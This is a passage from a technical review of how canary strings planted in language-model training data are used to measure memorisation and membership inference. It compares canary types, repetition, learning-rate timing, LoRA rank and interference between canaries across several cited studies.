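- **Rare pair:** a token that is unlikely to follow the one before it, judging by the same data.
- **Model-chosen:** the token to which the model gave the lowest probability before fine-tuning.
- **New token:** a token that the researchers added to the vocabulary and used only in canaries.

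The table gives the percentage of inserted canaries that the test detected in six of the models:

| Model | Random | Rarest token | Rare pair | Model-chosen | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 56.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.8 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 18.6 | 46.0 |
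| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 |

Rarest tokens and rare pairs beat random tokens on all ten models. New tokens gave the best result on seven, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, where they reached 49.6%, compared with 19.2% for the best method that left the vocabulary unchanged. On Llama, new tokens came last, but raising the learning rate increased their result there from 28.2% to 54.6%, so the ranking depends partly on the training settings.

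A random token is the hardest secret for an outsider to guess, but it isn't the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. If 15,000 of a vocabulary's 150,000 tokens are plausible in a conversation, a uniform draw will pick a plausible token one time in ten, while a tester who takes tokens from the bottom of a frequency list will avoid all the plausible ones.

Low probability can't be the whole explanation. The model-chosen token has the lowest probability by design, yet it did worse than the rarest token on seven of the ten models. The correction to a token's score also hardly grows once the token is improbable, as the previous section explained. Panda and colleagues point to the embedding table, where each token has its own row of numbers. If a token appears nowhere else in the fine-tuning data, its row behaves very differently depending on whether the model trained on the canary.

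A token that appears in only one canary makes that canary easy to detect, but the model can reduce its loss by making the token more likely everywhere, without linking it to the conversation before it. Detection therefore shows that the model trained on the token, but not that the model could supply it in the right place.

A one-token secret is also much shorter than the secret in a generic canary. According to Panda and colleagues, developers who test their own models with random canaries have used a prefix of 50 random tokens and a secret of 50 more. Longer secrets are easier to detect. Using eight random tokens instead of one raised the detection rate from 4.4% to 24.8% on GPT-2 small and from 40.6% to 57.8% on Pythia-1.4B. Secrets made of rare tokens still had higher detection rates on all six models in this comparison, by between 3 and 14 percentage points.

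The researchers then repeated the one-token experiment with the loss covering the whole sequence, as it does in pretraining. The test had to pick out one token's effect on the loss of an entire conversation, and detection of random secrets fell to between 0.4% and 3.6%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Detection of new tokens on Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 49.6% to 13.2%.

Panda and colleagues also compared random and natural openings under differentially private training, which limits how much one example can change the model and adds random noise. The privacy guarantee is a number, ε, with lower values meaning more privacy. An audit converts the success of a membership test into a minimum value for ε, so a canary that is easier to detect gives a higher figure. For GPT-2 small with a guaranteed ε of 4, canaries that ended in a new token gave 0.84 after a random opening and 0.63 after a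 real conversation. Panda and colleagues suggest that a real conversation has ordinary continuations that compete with the secret, whereas a random opening has none. This result supports using random text as context, even though random secrets did badly in the same audits, averaging 0.09 against 0.97 for new tokens.

### When many canaries share the same tokens

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated part of this comparison in pretraining. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens and conducted ten experiments in that single run. For the canary experiment, they appended 1, 8 or 32 tokens, which were random, rare or model-chosen, to conversations from a large dialogue dataset. Each combination had 4,000 conversations, which appeared 1, 4 or 16 times.

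Rare tokens leaked most, followed by model-chosen tokens and then random ones. Five of the ten models that Panda and colleagues fine-tuned showed the same order. Rare tokens were somewhat detectable even when a conversation appeared once or four times. The other two kinds leaked clearly only at 16 repetitions.

However, the researchers appended the same rare token to all 4,000 conversations in a group. The model was therefore trained on this token at least 4,000 times and could have learned that it follows dialogues. The experiment varied both how rare a token is elsewhere and how many canaries contain it, so the results can't separate their effects.

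*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which the kind of token made little difference to exposure. The researchers added ten-token prefixes to 1% of their fine-tuning texts. Each prefix used random tokens, the most common tokens in the data, the rarest tokens, or invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. The researchers measured exposure by comparing each prefix with 256 new ones of the same type.

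The design may explain the result. Each type drew its prefixes from a pool of ten tokens, and for the common and rare types the 256 alternatives used the same ten. Learning that these tokens occur at the start of a text therefore raised the likelihood of the real prefix and the alternatives equally. Only memory of the tokens' order could raise the score, and rarity doesn't make order easier to memorise. In the experiments of Panda and colleagues, however, memory of the token itself may have been enough to raise the score.

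### Canaries of gradually increasing perplexity

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, varied the perplexity of whole passages instead of comparing a few kinds of token. They wanted to help authors find out whether a developer had trained on their books. Like mapmakers who used to add invented streets to catch copyists, they put a distinctive sequence in each of 7,500 public-domain books. A partner team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens that included these books.

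The researchers generated 6,000 of the sequences with Llama 2 7B, another language model, at various temperatures, and the rest were passages from the books. They sorted the sequences into ten bands by perplexity under Llama 2, from 1 to about 100. To score membership, they divided the trained model's loss on a sequence by Llama 2's loss on it, which corrects for how hard the sequence is to predict. For comparison, they used new sequences made in the same way.

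Most of the traps failed. Sequences of 50 tokens that appeared 100 times gave an AUC of 0.521 if Llama 2 had written them and 0.492 if they came from the book, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Sequences of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times gave 0.748. For these, the AUC rose from about 0.65 in the lowest-perplexity bands to about 0.8 in the highest, and the correlation between perplexity and AUC across the ten bands was 0.715. Each band had only 50 inserted sequences, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

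Measured in bits per token, these results cover less than half the range from ordinary text to random tokens. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to 6.6 bits per token, while tokens drawn uniformly from this model's vocabulary of 32,000 would take at least 15 bits each.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested the rest of the range in fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B on two public datasets, excerpts from film reviews (SST-2) and news articles (AG News). They used Mistral-7B to generate 1,000 canaries, most of them 50 words long, and included each in the training data with a 50% chance. They adjusted the sampling temperature until the canaries reached a chosen perplexity. The highest perplexity, 100,000, matched that of random token sequences. To score a canary, they divided its probability under the trained model by its average probability under four similar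 models, two trained with that canary and two without it.

With four repetitions of each canary, the AUC rose steadily with perplexity and was highest for random tokens. A separate comparison used 12 repetitions and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the film-review data, the test detected 97.2% of canaries with a perplexity of 250, but only 14.8% of canaries made from real reviews, which were shorter, at 30 words. For news articles, where both kinds of canary had 50 words, the corresponding figures were 95.5% and 94.1%, so much of the difference in the film-review data may have come from length.

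### High-temperature canaries

Mitchell and colleagues found that detection can fall again before canaries become fully random. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. For each type of canary, they inserted 3,000 examples and held back 3,000 others, then scored the first 60 tokens of each example. The inserted canaries appeared 1, 3, 10 or 30 times. At ten repetitions, they replaced 6.4% of the training data, far more than a developer would normally accept.

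They compared their own canaries with five alternatives:

- 60 random tokens from the whole vocabulary
- real Enron emails that the model had not trained on
- a template filled with an invented name, age, address, job and telephone number
- 30 copies of a rare pair of tokens
- 30 tokens of a real email followed by 30 unusual ones that Gemma wrote

For their own canaries, the researchers prompted Gemma to write a plausible internal email from an American energy company around the year 2000, and varied the sampling temperature. At temperature *T*, a token that normally has probability *p* gets a probability proportional to *p* to the power of 1/*T*. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one brings them closer together. Even a moderate increase has a large effect when the vocabulary is large.

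Suppose a model gives one obvious token almost all the probability and each of 260,000 others a probability of one in ten billion. Sampling at temperature 1 picks one of the others about once in 38,000 draws. This rises to 5% of draws at temperature 1.5, 72% at 2, and 99% at 3.

Real models have many plausible tokens at each step, but the published examples show a similar change. At 0.8, Gemma wrote a sensible email about a delayed propane delivery. At 1.5, the email was odd but readable. At 2, it began normally but broke down partway through into fragments of several languages. At 3, the email had a recognisable subject line, followed by text that looks like random tokens.

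Mitchell and colleagues scored membership by how much fine-tuning had raised a canary's probability. The high-temperature canaries did best at every number of repetitions, with temperature 3 the best of these. Random tokens did poorly with fewer than 30 repetitions. The size of the gap is surprising, because canaries at temperature 3 look much like random tokens. The researchers point out that Gemma chose each token based on the previous ones, which leaves some structure even at temperature 3. The subject line may also help, since it gives each canary a distinctive opening in familiar words.

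The reconstruction test, in which the model has to continue a canary from its first 50 tokens, ranked the canaries differently. Canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8, 1 and 1.5 had the highest success rates, even after the researchers subtracted successes on held-back canaries, because the model is more likely to generate such sequences in the first place. The researchers left the repeated pairs out of this test because any model can continue a pattern that the prompt repeats 25 times.

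A model other than the one under test can generate the canaries. The smaller Gemma 3 1B generated canaries at temperature 2, and with ten repetitions the 12-billion-parameter model memorised them so well that the membership test separated them perfectly from held-back ones. The two models share a tokeniser and similar pretraining data, and the researchers didn't try canaries from an unrelated model.

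### How many parameters the training can change

Mitchell and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in their main experiments, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Many layers of a network multiply their input by a large table of numbers, *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *AB*, where *A* and *B* are much thinner tables, and trains only *A* and *B* while *W* stays fixed.

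If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At rank 4, *A* has four columns and *B* has four rows, so together they hold 32,000 numbers. At rank 64, they hold 512,000. The rank also limits how training can change the layer, because *AB* can alter the layer's output in only as many independent directions as the rank.

Mitchell and colleagues varied the rank on Gemma 3 1B, with ten repetitions of each canary, and looked for the temperature that made membership easiest to detect:

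| Trainable part | Best temperature for membership inference |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.8 to 1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 2 |
| Whole model | Every temperature above 1 reached the maximum score, as did random tokens |

The best canaries are less natural when training can change more of the model. A possible reason is that a small adapter can strengthen patterns the model already has but can't build many new ones. An email about propane deliveries consists mostly of familiar patterns, while a random string links unrelated tokens.

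The best temperature also fell when training left a weaker trace. In another experiment with Gemma 3 1B at rank 64, each canary appeared only once, and the researchers limited each example's influence and added a little noise. When they stopped training early, only canaries at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 exceeded their threshold for worrying leakage, which corresponds to detecting 75% of members with 25% false positives. With ten repetitions and no noise, the best temperature at the same rank had been 2.

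*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* reports that LoRA protects atypical data more than other methods do. Its researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1B on data that resembled its pretraining data and on data that didn't. These are the AUCs of a simple test that compares the loss of the fine-tuned model with that of the original, for training without added noise:

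| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, similar to the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| English chats with summaries, unlike the pretraining data | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| German Wikipedia, least like the pretraining data | 0.82 | 0.99 |

LoRA made a large difference to both atypical datasets and hardly any to the emails. But German Wikipedia was easier to detect than the chats, even though it was about twice as far from the pretraining data by the researchers' measure. A stronger attack gave the same order for LoRA, scoring 0.86 on the chats and 1.00 on German Wikipedia. The datasets differ in many other ways, so distance from the pretraining data is at best a rough guide to how well LoRA will prevent a text from being detected.

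These findings are hard to reconcile with *The Canary's Echo*. Meeus and colleagues also used LoRA at rank 4, and in their experiment detection kept rising up to random tokens. Mitchell and colleagues found that rank 4 favoured canaries close to ordinary text. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- Mistral-7B is a larger model than Gemma 3 1B, so an adapter of the same rank has more parameters. The one for Mistral had 10.7 million.
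- Meeus and colleagues inserted about 500 canaries, and Mitchell and colleagues inserted 3,000. At 18 bits per token, 3,000 random canaries of 60 tokens hold 3.2 million bits, probably more than three times as much as the random canaries in the other experiment.
- Meeus and colleagues compared each canary with models that had and hadn't trained on it, which can reveal weaker traces than a comparison with the original model.

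Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The number of canaries would be the easiest to check, by repeating the Gemma experiment with 500 canaries instead of 3,000.

### Canaries in text that the model generates

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private text and release only new text that the model writes. An outsider then can't measure the model's loss on a canary and has to look for traces of the canary in the released text.

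Meeus and colleagues had their fine-tuned Mistral models write as many film reviews or news articles as the original datasets contained. They counted how often each word followed another in this text and used the counts to estimate the probability of each canary. As before, they compared this estimate with those from models that had and hadn't trained on the canary.

With 16 repetitions, detection rose at first as perplexity increased, then fell towards chance for the strangest canaries, even though these were the easiest to detect from the model itself. A model may have memorised a bizarre string but still be unlikely to begin it when asked for a positive film review. The sampling method made this even less likely, because it allowed only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

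Even the more natural canaries left only weak traces in the generated text. A canary had to appear 16 times in the training data before the generated text leaked about as much information as the model itself did after one or two appearances. The generated text almost never contained a whole canary. The canary the researchers detected most confidently happened to include the stock phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice, and this phrase also appeared in the generated reviews. The longest match was 52 of the canary's 296 characters.

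The researchers then combined natural and unusual text in the same canary. Each began with words from a real review or article and continued with words that Mistral wrote at high temperature. They kept the overall perplexity at 31, so canaries with longer natural openings had stranger endings. The table shows how well the generated text revealed them after 16 repetitions:

| Length of natural opening | Film reviews: AUC | Film reviews: detected at 1% false positives | News: AUC | News: detected at 1% false positives |
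|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 8.1% | 0.692 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.715 | 5.7% | 0.646 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0.725 | 6.9% | 0.716 | 6.9% |
| 30 | 0.760 | 6.9% | 0.710 | 5.5% |
| Whole canary | 0.741 | 10.1% | 0.676 | 3.9% |

Meeus and colleagues conclude that canaries with a natural opening and an unusual ending work best. The AUCs support this only weakly. With about 500 canaries on each side, chance can easily move an AUC by 0.015, and the best of these mixed canaries beat the next best design by 0.019 for film reviews and 0.024 for news. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no mixed canary was best in either dataset. The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that a canary needs some natural text to influence what the model writes.

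Mitchell and colleagues used a more sensitive test on generated text and found that quite strange canaries could still leave a trace. They generated 100,000 emails with their fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on these emails, and ran the ordinary membership test on that copy. A canary might make related words or topics slightly more common across thousands of emails, and these small shifts can add up in the second model.

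They measured detection with a number called μ. If the scores of inserted and held-back canaries form two bell curves of equal width, μ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It is 0 when the two groups are indistinguishable.

| Canary | μ, 10 repetitions | Detected at 1% false positives, 10 repetitions | μ, 3 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% | Not tested |
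| Real emails | 1.45 | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Real opening, unusual ending | 2.04 | 17.2% | 0.39 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 0.70 |
| Temperature 1 | 2.23 | 18.0% | 0.48 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 2.21 | 20.8% | 0.57 |
| Temperature 2 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 0.36 |
| Temperature 2.5 | 2.41 | 28.4% | 0.31 |
| Temperature 3 | 2.52 | 24.3% | 0.26 |

Among the canaries generated at different temperatures, the least random did best at three repetitions and those at temperature 3 did worst. At ten repetitions, μ was about the same at temperatures 2 and 3, the detection rate was highest at temperature 2, and random tokens had the lowest score of any canary type.

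When Mitchell and colleagues instead counted pairs of adjacent tokens, as Meeus and colleagues had done with words, μ stayed below 0.27 for every type of canary. Canaries with a real opening and an unusual ending ranked first, consistent with the design Meeus and colleagues recommend. Mitchell and colleagues also let the model choose from its whole vocabulary, so improbable tokens had some chance of appearing in the emails. Either difference could explain why strange canaries survived in their generated text but not in the earlier study.

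### Whether memorisation rises or peaks with atypicality

Membership inference on the model itself usually gets easier as canaries go from ordinary text to moderately strange text. Meeus and colleagues saw this with copyright traps up to a perplexity of 100, and Mitchell and colleagues saw it with high-temperature emails, except at the lowest LoRA rank. Results differ for stranger canaries. In *The Canary's Echo*, detection kept improving up to random tokens. When Mitchell and colleagues trained a whole model, detection reached its maximum for both strange and random canaries. With LoRA at rank 64, it peaked before the canaries became completely random.

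A peak is plausible even for a test that favours surprising text. Once every token in a canary is improbable, lowering their probability further hardly strengthens the training signal but removes the remaining structure that the model could build on. More repetitions or more trainable parameters should then move the peak towards random text, as they did for Mitchell and colleagues. With many of both, every strange canary may reach the maximum score, in which case the test can't show whether there is a peak.

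When the model has to write out the canary, moderately unusual text works better than random text, so results peak with less unusual canaries. The same applies to generated text, although a sensitive enough test can detect traces of much stranger canaries.

The evidence that membership inference works best on canaries that are not fully random comes mainly from one research group, and it rests on the gap between canaries sampled at temperature 3 and canaries made of uniformly random tokens. A tester could examine this gap by shuffling the tokens within the temperature-3 canaries. If the shuffled canaries scored as poorly as random tokens, the structure left in the token order at temperature 3 would explain the gap. If they scored as well as the originals, the choice of tokens would have to explain it, since even at temperature 3 Gemma doesn't pick all 260,000 tokens equally often.

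Random sequences are fairly typical of some kinds of data, such as DNA. DNA has only four letters, so a random sequence takes two bits per letter to encode, and real genomes are hard to compress much below that. A model trained on genomes would therefore have only slightly higher loss on random DNA than on much of its ordinary data. This makes random DNA closer to a natural-looking canary than to a generic one, and the results for random text may not apply to it.

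Nobody has tested canaries across the whole range from ordinary text to uniform noise in a model trained from scratch. The copyright traps had perplexities of at most 100, and Bordt and Pawelczyk added random tokens only to the ends of conversations. The MADLAD-400 models are much closer to the models in these two experiments than to LoRA, because training changed all their parameters. That should favour random canaries in a membership test, but each canary was a tiny part of a very large corpus, a condition the fine-tuning experiments don't reproduce.

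## How repetition, timing and other canaries change the measurement

The same canary can score no better than chance in one training run and reach the maximum in another, depending on how often it appears, when it appears and which other canaries are in the data. A comparison of generic with natural-looking canaries is fair only if these conditions are the same for both. Most of the evidence comes from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who kept the codes out of the input in all the runs described here.

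### Repetition

More repetitions usually mean higher exposure, but the rise can be sudden. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on questions about financial tables, median exposure was 2.46 after 16 appearances of each canary and 13.29, the maximum, after 32.

Such a steep curve makes comparisons at a single repetition count unreliable. Suppose one kind of canary needs half as many repetitions as another to get the same result. On this curve, the gap between them would be almost 11 bits if each were planted 16 times, but there would be no gap at 64 times, because both would be at the maximum.

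The effect of repetition also depends on the size of the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, inserting the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora up to 256 times each. On nearly all their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with repetition in the larger corpus. A hundred copies of a canary are therefore a much weaker dose in MADLAD-400 than in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples.

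### Position in training and the learning rate

Schwarzschild and colleagues planted 64 canaries eight times each in the data for an email-rewriting task and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Median exposure was 3.26 when all eight appearances fell in the first fifth of training and 6.80 when they fell in the last fifth. The typical code ranked about 1,040th among the 10,000 possible codes in the first case and about 90th in the second.

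Many training runs don't use a constant learning rate. Under cosine decay, the rate starts high and follows half a cosine wave down towards zero. The researchers compared cosine decay with a constant rate on GPT-OSS-20B, again with eight appearances. The cosine rate started at twice the constant rate, and the last column below is based on the assumption that it ended at zero.

| Position of the appearances | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, cosine decay | Average cosine rate as a multiple of the constant rate |
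|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 | 1.94 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 | 1.00 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 | 0.06 |

At a constant learning rate, every canary causes steps of similar size, and late canaries have less training after them to overwrite what the model stored. Under cosine decay, the steps are tiny by the time late canaries appear, so the model hardly learns them. Early canaries cause large steps, and the later steps that could overwrite them keep shrinking. In the middle fifth of training, where the two learning rates are equal on average, the scores are also close.

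The two runs started at different learning rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the middle position scored highest in one of the three cosine repetitions. But the reversal also appeared in four image-reading models for which the researchers matched the peak learning rates. In every repetition with every model, late canaries scored lower than early ones under cosine decay and higher than early ones at a constant rate.

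The model also has more time to forget early canaries before the final test. To remove this difference, the researchers tested each group of canaries in the image-reading models 16 to 23 updates (training steps on one batch of examples) after its last appearance. Late canaries still scored lower under cosine decay and higher at a constant learning rate. Under cosine decay, the model therefore seems to learn late canaries less well. At a constant rate, forgetting can't be the only reason that late canaries score higher, so something earlier in training may have made them easier to learn.

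In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary training data. They measured the final model's loss on each training batch, in the order the batches had appeared. In one run, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The final model had the lowest loss on batches from before the drop, even though it had seen others more recently.

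Their explanation starts from AdamW, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The final weights are then a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update *i* counts in proportion to

η*ᵢ*λ × (1 − η*ᵢ*₊₁λ) × (1 − η*ᵢ*₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η*ₜ*λ)

where η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of the shrinking and *t* is the last step. The first factor favours data seen at a high learning rate, and the others favour recent data. By itself, this formula overestimates how well a model retains early batches, because an update loses its effect as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a correction for how far training had progressed when the batch appeared.

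Weight decay can't have erased much in the runs with image-reading models. For three of the four models, the decay coefficient λ was 0.01 and the learning rate peaked at 0.00002, so 313 updates would shrink a weight by less than 0.01%. Any forgetting must have come almost entirely from training on other examples.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with cosine learning-rate decay, canaries that appeared twice had higher median exposure if the appearances were 125 updates apart than if they were 16 apart, even with the second appearance at the same point in training. The wider gap also put the first appearance at a higher learning rate, so this doesn't show that spacing itself helps memorisation.

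### How quickly models forget

Models forget an example fastest just after training on it. Bordt and Pawelczyk followed individual batches during pretraining and found that a batch's probability jumped as soon as the model trained on it, then lost much of the gain. *FOREVER* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-0.6B learned a series of tasks, it forgot earlier ones about seven times faster at first than later. A canary may therefore score much higher when tested 20 updates after its last appearance than when tested 2,000 updates after.

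A model can forget nearly all of the text inserted early in pretraining. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. Inserting the texts only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout training.

The learning rate affects forgetting as well as learning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes models with 6 million parameters that learned English and then Spanish, each to a fixed loss. They forgot less English when the learning rate was high for English and low for Spanish. Canaries seen early in training under cosine decay have the same advantage, because the learning rate is high while the model learns them and low afterwards.

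Whether models forget atypical text more slowly is less clear. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorised sequences that Pythia models had seen more than five times in training with those seen at most five times. At many points in training, it simulated an update on other data and checked whether this pushed the model towards or away from a sequence. The other data increasingly pushed the model away from the frequent sequences, so the model needed repeated copies to keep them, but the average push for the rare sequences was close to zero.

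Generic canaries might last for the same reason, since little other text uses their token combinations. But the rare sequences in this study were mostly natural English, and the researchers chose them because the final model had retained them, which excluded any sequences that other data had erased. The average push was also near zero for sequences the model had not memorised, so a lack of interference alone doesn't make a model memorise a sequence.

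### How canaries affect one another

A canary's exposure can change when other canaries are repeated more often, even if its own repetitions and positions stay fixed. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B with 64 canaries that each appeared four times, median exposure was 3.36. When they raised some canaries to 16, 32 or 64 appearances, median exposure for those still at four rose to the maximum of 13.29.

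The second design also replaced more of the ordinary data. It had 1,856 canary examples out of 10,003, compared with 256 in the first, so the extra repetitions may not be the only cause. The same problem affects an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in which the researchers replaced 336 ordinary examples with 28 heavily repeated canaries. Median exposure for canaries that appeared only once rose from 4.11 to 6.99, but in the largest image-reading model it fell slightly, from 2.43 to 2.03.

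A third experiment used the same examples and changed only their order. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 64 canaries that each appeared eight times, the last time about 95% of the way through training. They added a second set of 64, also with eight appearances each, which ended either shortly before or shortly after the first set. Exposure was higher for 86% of the first set when the second set ended before it, and the median increase was 4.77 bits. Without the second set, median exposure was between the medians for the two orders. Earlier canaries may have helped the model learn later ones, later canaries may have overwritten earlier ones, or both.

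Familiarity with the format alone can't explain the higher scores, because exposure ranks a code only against others in the same format. Perhaps the repeated canaries taught the model to connect codes with names, which made later connections easier to learn. Seeing many examples of the format was not enough to raise exposure in a single run where the researchers replaced the 64 repeated canaries with 512 different ones that appeared once each. Median exposure for the first set was then 1.16, compared with 7.21 after the repeated canaries and 1.91 with no additional canaries.

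Two pretraining studies found little interaction between different kinds of inserted text. Wei and colleagues trained separate models with only copyright, privacy or test-set material, and each matched the model that had received all three. Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training a model on the data for one experiment at a time and found no significant effect on the results of the others. But both checks compared different kinds of material, such as biographies and test questions. Canaries generated the same way have far more in common, so they may affect one another.

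### Selecting canaries that interfere less

Interference is a particular problem when testers plant many canaries in a single run and include each with a probability of one half. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) defines interference using the score gap, which is how much a canary's score rises when that canary is in the training data. Without interference, this gap would be the same whichever other canaries were present. Interference is therefore measured as the variance of the gap across different sets of other canaries, divided by the square of the average gap. For example, if the gap is 1 with half of the sets and 3 with the other half, the average is 2, the variance is 1 and interference is 0.25.

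Their method, IBIS, has two stages:

1. It estimates how removing each training example would change the scores of that example and of the others. It then picks examples with a large effect on their own score and a small effect on the scores of those already chosen.
2. It adjusts the chosen examples to make them easier to detect, with a penalty when the model represents two of them in similar ways.

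The researchers tested IBIS on image classifiers, with 1,000 canaries for the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. The penalty reduced interference about tenfold and raised the detection rate from 11% to 31%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detection rate was 5% for randomly chosen photographs, which is no better than guessing, and 22% for photographs with wrong labels. On the related CIFAR-100 collection, the rate for IBIS was only slightly higher than for wrong labels, at 35% compared with 33%.

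The first stage could work for text if a tester had a large pool of candidate canaries. The second stage is harder to transfer because it changes pixel values gradually, whereas a token can only be replaced by another token. The method also selects for detectability, so its canaries are less representative of ordinary examples than randomly chosen ones.

### Interactions among generic canaries

Nobody has measured these effects for the generic canaries in MADLAD-400, so what follows is inference. Canaries made up almost a fifth of the training examples in the GPT-OSS-20B experiment with mixed repetition counts, whereas generic canaries make up about one in 900,000 in MADLAD-400. If they are spread evenly, the model has far more time to forget one before it is trained on the next, which should weaken their interactions. But almost no other text resembles them, so what the model learns about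 their shared features may persist from one canary to the next.

Earlier generic canaries could teach the model what random strings are like in general, making later canaries look more memorised than they are. Comparing the later canaries with held-back strings removes this effect.

Earlier canaries could also reduce real memorisation of later ones. If the whole source is visible, the earlier canaries may teach the model to copy, and it would then store almost nothing about the later ones. Held-back strings can't correct for this, because the drop in memorisation would be real.

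Canaries with a shared prefix also interfere with each other. Training on one raises the probability of its first unique token and lowers the probabilities of the tokens that follow the prefix in the others. The interference should be strongest at this position because the contexts differ afterwards.

Two canaries may be dependent even if they share no tokens. A model may represent two different random strings in much the same way, as noise, in which case training on one could affect the other. Dagréou and colleagues penalise similarity between the model's internal representations of images rather than between the images themselves.

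A real outlier usually appears without thousands of similar examples that could strengthen or weaken the model's memory of it. To estimate how much such examples matter, a tester could plant the same 100 random strings in two training runs, one with 10,000 other random strings and one with ordinary text in their place. If the 100 strings scored differently in the two runs, the result from the run with the extra strings would be a poor guide to how well a model memorises a lone outlier.

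### What an audit should report

Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend that auditors report the training settings and the timing of the canaries, and test whether their conclusions survive plausible changes in both. For two sets of canary scores to be comparable, readers need at least the following:

- the number of different canaries, the repetitions of each, and the share of the training data they replaced
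- the recipes for all canaries in the run, including any shared prefixes and any canaries planted for other tests
- the position of each appearance and the gaps between appearances
- the batch size, the number of updates, the training method and the full learning-rate schedule
- the number of updates between each canary's last appearance and the test
- the scores of held-back canaries from the same recipe, the maximum possible score and the number of separate training runs

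A comparison of generic and natural-looking canaries also needs matched positions in training. To study timing in Qwen3-14B, Schwarzschild and colleagues placed half the canaries early and half late, then swapped the positions in a second run. Late placement gave the higher score in 87 of 96 comparisons. A tester could swap the positions of random and natural-looking canaries in the same way, so that neither kind benefits from better placement. Since the two kinds may also affect each other, the tester should repeat the comparison with each kind in its own run.

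## What results on generic canaries say about ordinary training data

Developers plant random strings in training data to learn about the emails, books and code that they can't test one by one. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that it remains uncertain whether results on canaries carry over to other training records, but some conclusions are much safer than others. Developers might cite a result on generic canaries as evidence that a model can store arbitrary strings, that one training recipe causes more memorisation than another, that real outliers are at risk, or that the model memorises ordinary text at a certain rate. The evidence that a model can store arbitrary strings can be close to conclusive, but results on random strings alone can't establish a rate for ordinary text.

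### Whether a model can store arbitrary strings

Extracting one canary is enough to show that the model memorised it, as long as the prompt left out the tokens the model had to produce, because guessing them by chance is practically impossible.

Because the tester drew the canaries at random, the share that the model reproduces is a fair estimate of the chance that it would reproduce any other string drawn in the same way and planted under the same conditions. The estimate doesn't apply to strings with a different length, number of repetitions or kind of opening, and a file of real passwords differs in all three.

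Cooper and colleagues point out that failure to extract anything is not evidence against memorisation. Another prompt might work, the model may have copied from the source during training, or the canaries may have appeared in training when the learning rate was low.

### Whether one training recipe memorises more than another

Canaries are well suited to comparing training methods. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same canaries in the same positions and changes only the training method. If the scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same method, the change affects how well models memorise random strings, but it may not affect memorisation of ordinary text in the same way.

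Corpus size and model size seem to have similar effects on the memorisation of generic canaries and ordinary training data. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added the same 80-character random sequence to 256 documents and trained models on up to 12 billion tokens. The sequence became harder to detect as the corpus grew and easier to detect in larger models. In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues found both effects with book passages, biographies and test questions.

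Low-rank adaptation is a counterexample. Compared with full fine-tuning, it made two atypical datasets much harder to detect but hardly protected emails that resembled the pretraining data. A developer who compared the two methods only on random strings could greatly overestimate how well low-rank adaptation protects ordinary emails.

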